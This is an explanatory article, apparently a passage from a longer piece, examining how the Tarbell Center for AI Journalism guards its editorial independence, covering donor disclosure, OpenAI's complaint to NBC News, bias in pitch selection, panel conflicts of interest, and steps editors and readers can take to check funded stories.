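According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, described two firewalls in October 2026: one between donors and Tarbell's work, and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. Crosson was discussing the new institutional grants, so he was describing the whole organization rather than a rule written for freelance grants.

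The promises about reporting grants are more specific. Creative Writing News says recipients have complete autonomy over their reporting and donors have no influence on editorial decisions. The Dossier, citing Tarbell's website, adds that staff never see or shape a story before publication and that every funded story carries a disclosure line. The essay is hostile, and inventing safeguards would have weakened its case, so it is probably right about these.

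The rules for Tarbell's other programs are similar but not identical.

| | Reporting grants | Fellowship | Institutional grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | A panel, with Tarbell's staff deciding when judges disagree | Tarbell and the host newsrooms, which both interview candidates | Tarbell, by a process it hasn't described in detail |
| Who controls the story | The journalist and the outlet | The host newsroom | The recipient newsroom |
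| What readers learn | A disclosure line in each story | Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support | Probably the same request |

Tarbell also publishes the names of donors who give more than $10,000. That covers nearly all of its money, but a smaller gift can still create a conflict. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, recommended a gift of exactly $10,000 in 2025. In a comment that Manifund reproduces, Hobbhahn wrote that several journalists in Tarbell's program had contacted him for articles. He found them well prepared, and their questions critical instead of "softball". That is useful testimony from someone they interviewed, but he was also helping to fund them. (The gift is public anyway, because Manifund lists it.)

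Outsiders can check the donor list and the disclosure line, but not the other safeguards. Still, none of Tarbell's main critics has produced an example of a donor or Tarbell employee changing a story. Even The Dossier concedes that there is no public memo giving orders to reporters.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The best-known dispute about Tarbell's independence involved the fellowship, not a reporting grant. In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. One of them was the Future of Life Institute, which had given Tarbell money (in 2024, according to Civic Tech Field Guide).

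OpenAI complained privately to NBC. The company objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting, Tani reported that December. NBC then added a disclosure to the published story that the institute was one of Tarbell's funders.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which should have been there from the start. The Future of Life Institute has provided only about 1% of Tarbell's recorded income (a larger share by 2025, when the total was smaller), but readers would want to know that an organization in the story helped fund the program paying the reporter.

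But the complaint didn't show the story was wrong, and other reporting supports the basic facts. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* covers OpenAI's subpoenas to two other nonprofits, Encode and The Midas Project. The Midas Project's founder said OpenAI had demanded all the group's communications with journalists. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, didn't deny the subpoenas but disputed why OpenAI sent them. He said they were part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

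Crosson told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, none of whom would speak on the record, said that fellows answer to the outlet's editors, not to Tarbell. Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving said on the record that the grantmaker has "no involvement in coverage decisions".

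The same problem could easily arise with a reporting grant. The usual disclosure line names Tarbell but not Tarbell's donors, so NBC's readers wouldn't have learned about the Future of Life Institute from it. An editor has to compare the people and organizations in the story with the donor list.

This problem is larger with Coefficient Giving, because it has provided almost nine-tenths of Tarbell's recorded money. Tani says it has ties to Anthropic, and The Dossier calls Dustin Moskovitz a major shareholder in the company. If that is right, Tarbell's main donor has a financial interest in Anthropic, which a funded investigation of OpenAI could help and an investigation of Anthropic could hurt. Tani notes that Tarbell fellows have produced scoops critical of both companies, which is mildly reassuring, but readers of a grant-funded story about either one should still be told about the connection.

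### Choosing which stories to fund

Tarbell's critics mostly argue that it can have influence without editing drafts. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, made this point about the fellowship. He quoted Crosson's promise of a strict firewall and replied that Tarbell had already used its influence when it selected the fellows.

The Dossier applies the argument to reporting grants. Its main point is that an organization that decides which pitches are worth thousands of dollars has a kind of editorial power before the stories are written. The essay is partisan, with a long passage on Moskovitz's donations to Democrats, and it treats nearly all critical coverage of AI as fearmongering, but its point about the grants doesn't depend on any of that.

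Tarbell can strongly affect the balance of coverage through its choice of which pitches to fund. Suppose it receives 60 good pitches, half of which would embarrass AI companies and half the campaigners who want to restrain them. It funds 18 of the pitches about companies and two of those about campaigners. All 20 stories could be accurate, and nobody at Tarbell would have to read a draft, but there would be nine times as many funded investigations of the companies as of the campaigners.

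The argument can't show that any of the 20 stories is wrong, or that Tarbell chooses this way, since nobody outside Tarbell can see the rejected pitches. Even the full list of applications might be hard to interpret. If reporters guess that Tarbell wants stories about reckless companies, they will mostly pitch those, and even a fair panel would pick a lopsided set of winners.

Every newspaper editor makes choices like these, but Tarbell's differ because they affect many outlets at once and because most of its money comes from one donor with strong views on AI. Still, Tarbell can't make anyone publish a story, and its few dozen grants a year fund a tiny part of all AI coverage. The grants probably have the most influence on narrow subjects that few reporters investigate, such as safety testing inside AI companies.

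Tarbell also influences the pitches by announcing what it wants. The first category in its 2024 call, as Ogar summarized it, was "Harms from AI". That category was gone by 2026. One of the six focus areas is now "accountability reporting" on AI companies, and none is specifically about AI's benefits, though the broad category for explainers and analysis could include a story about AI finding a new drug.

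The imbalance is clearer in the institutional grants. According to Abu-Fadel, Tarbell's priorities include how frontier AI companies and their political allies influence US politics and regulation. No matching priority covers groups on the other side, although they also seek influence. Tani recalls a 2023 Politico report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" and which paid for fellows working on AI in the offices of Senate Democrats.

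A reporter could pitch a similar investigation today under AI policy and politics. Such a pitch would be a good test of the first firewall because it would be about Tarbell's largest donor. Crosson says the institutional grants will let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

### The evidence from fellows' coverage

The Washington Examiner looked for bias in the published work by reviewing articles by the 2025 fellows. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics, and wrote that many of the angles were popular with AI safety advocates in the effective altruism movement.

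This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The Examiner's examples include deepfakes, cheating, eating disorders, bigotry in AI models and the energy use of data centers. Those are ordinary subjects for a technology reporter, and people with no interest in effective altruism worry about them too. The Examiner also didn't compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets. If the others covered the same subjects, Tarbell's money may have changed very little.

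The article itself offers another explanation for the gloomy headlines: readers pay more attention to bad news. It acknowledges that some fellows wrote positive stories and that host outlets fact-check fellows' work as they do any other. Crosson replied that Tarbell supports journalism "from a wide range of perspectives".

The Examiner makes a better point about money. Outside funding can change which subjects get covered even if every editor behaves well, because a newsroom that is cutting staff can still afford a reporter someone else pays for. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary came from Tarbell. Reporting grants work the same way on a smaller scale, by making an AI story cheaper for an editor than a story about schools.

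Tani is more concerned about trust than bias. He praises the fellows' work but argues that, when so few people trust the media, editors "may want to think twice" about journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view. Semafor, where Tani works, briefly had a Tarbell fellow in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. The concern applies less to reporting grants, because they fund one story rather than a reporter's salary for a year, though readers who distrust the funder may not care about the difference.

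### Panel members' ties to Tarbell

Two of the five panel members named for the March 2026 round had ties to Tarbell. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, which Tarbell publishes. Casey Newton had worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, according to Kevin Roose, who told Semafor that Tarbell hadn't interfered with editorial decisions.

In October 2026, Newton and Roose's new show received its $480,000 institutional grant. There is no evidence that Newton had any part in that decision, and nothing in the public accounts of the award connects it to the panel, which was for reporting grants. It is still awkward for Tarbell to call a panel independent and then, within the year, give a large grant to a show that one of the panel's members co-hosts.

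A recusal rule would help by requiring panel members to step aside when they have a personal or financial interest in an application. Tarbell may have such a rule, but it doesn't appear to have published it. If a reporter applied with a letter from *The Wall Street Journal*, for example, it isn't clear whether Sharon Weinberger, who works there, could score the pitch.

Transformer has a stricter public rule for its own reporters. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter with a significant conflict of interest, such as a spouse at an AI company, from directly covering that company. A similar rule for the panel could be written in a paragraph.

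Staff make the final decision when judges disagree, so their role matters too. The Dossier doesn't define disagreement. Five people scoring a pitch will rarely give it identical marks, so staff could be deciding only a few close cases or a large share of the pitches.

### The offer to publish in Transformer

In 2024, Tarbell offered to consider stories for Transformer when no editor had shown interest. The offer must have appealed to freelancers, but it weakened the second firewall. An outside editor can reject a funded story, cut it or demand more evidence, but Tarbell both funds and publishes any grant story that runs in Transformer.

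Transformer says it is editorially independent of both Tarbell and its funders, that the funders don't choose or review stories, and that it discloses the relationship when it reports on them. It openly covers AI from the view that there is a real chance of systems that would "radically reshape society" and pose large risks, though it says it welcomes debate beyond that. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so a grant story published there would have had the same main donor behind the reporting and the publication.

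It is unclear whether Transformer ever published a story this way. Neither the 2025 call nor GFMD's listing of the July 2026 round includes the offer. Applicants now need interest from an outlet before Tarbell pays them, which is better for independence, even if it is harder for freelancers.

### The hope of more money

Firewalls don't stop journalists and editors from thinking about future grants. A freelancer who has received one grant may want another, and an outlet that publishes a funded story may also want a fellow or, since October, an institutional grant worth 50 times as much. Both have a reason to avoid annoying Tarbell, even if nobody there ever asks for anything.

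Some newsrooms already have ties to Tarbell through both its fellowship and its grants. Tarbell lists *MIT Technology Review* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism among past hosts of fellows, and both also produced grant-funded stories that Tarbell showed to donors. NPR is a partner newsroom for the fellowship and received an institutional grant. None of this shows that anyone has softened a story, though self-censorship would be very hard to detect from outside. An editor can reduce the risk by keeping the people who apply for grants out of decisions about coverage of Tarbell and its donors.

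### OpenAI's journalism funding

OpenAI pays for journalism programs as well. Its latest gift to the Lenfest Institute's fellowships was $10 million, half in cash and half in credits for its products (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026). It also renewed its support for the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, with $5 million (Axios, *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). Together these commitments are worth about $15 million, more than the minimum Tarbell has promised for institutional grants by the end of 2027.

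The American Journalism Project's money from OpenAI mainly helps newsrooms build and use AI tools rather than investigate AI companies. It still gives those newsrooms a reason to stay on good terms with a company they may need to cover. Tom Rubin of OpenAI told Axios that the partnerships show "the technology can benefit society", so the company hopes to improve how people see AI.

The Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) describes such deals as part of a longer history of news organizations depending on technology companies, and argues that tech leaders want influence over journalism. An editor who turns down Tarbell's money to stay independent should scrutinize OpenAI's just as closely, though OpenAI's funding doesn't excuse gaps in Tarbell's disclosures.

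### How to check a funded story

Many nonprofit newsrooms adopt the editorial independence standard of their association, the Institute for Nonprofit News. Mountain State Spotlight's *Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces the standard, which requires a newsroom to keep full authority over its content and a firewall between coverage decisions and all sources of revenue. The newsroom may consider donations for coverage of particular topics.

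A Tarbell-funded story can meet that standard, which is mostly about who controls the journalism and says little about a funder choosing among pitches. Filter's *Editorial Independence Policy* goes further on disclosure. The magazine identifies every article that a restricted grant paid for, and its publisher names donors who give $500 or more in a year, a threshold one-twentieth of Tarbell's. (Individuals can insist on anonymity, though.)

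For an editor considering a funded story, these steps would catch most of the problems above:

- Get it in writing that Tarbell won't see the draft and that the grant doesn't depend on what the reporter finds.
- Compare everyone in the story, and their main competitors, with Tarbell's donor list.
- If there is a match, name the donor in the disclosure line. For example: "The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism helped pay for this story. The Future of Life Institute, which appears in it, is one of Tarbell's donors."
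- Ask the reporter what they found that didn't fit the original pitch. If the answer is nothing, ask who they didn't call.

A reader can't see the contract or the notes, but can still do a fair amount:

- Look for the disclosure line, which is often at the very end, and then look up Tarbell's donors.
- Check whether the main claims rest on documents, named sources or data that someone else could examine, and whether the company had a chance to reply.
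- For a subject that matters to you, read something by an outlet that took no money from Tarbell or from the companies involved. Selection affects which stories exist, so even a careful reading of one story won't reveal it.
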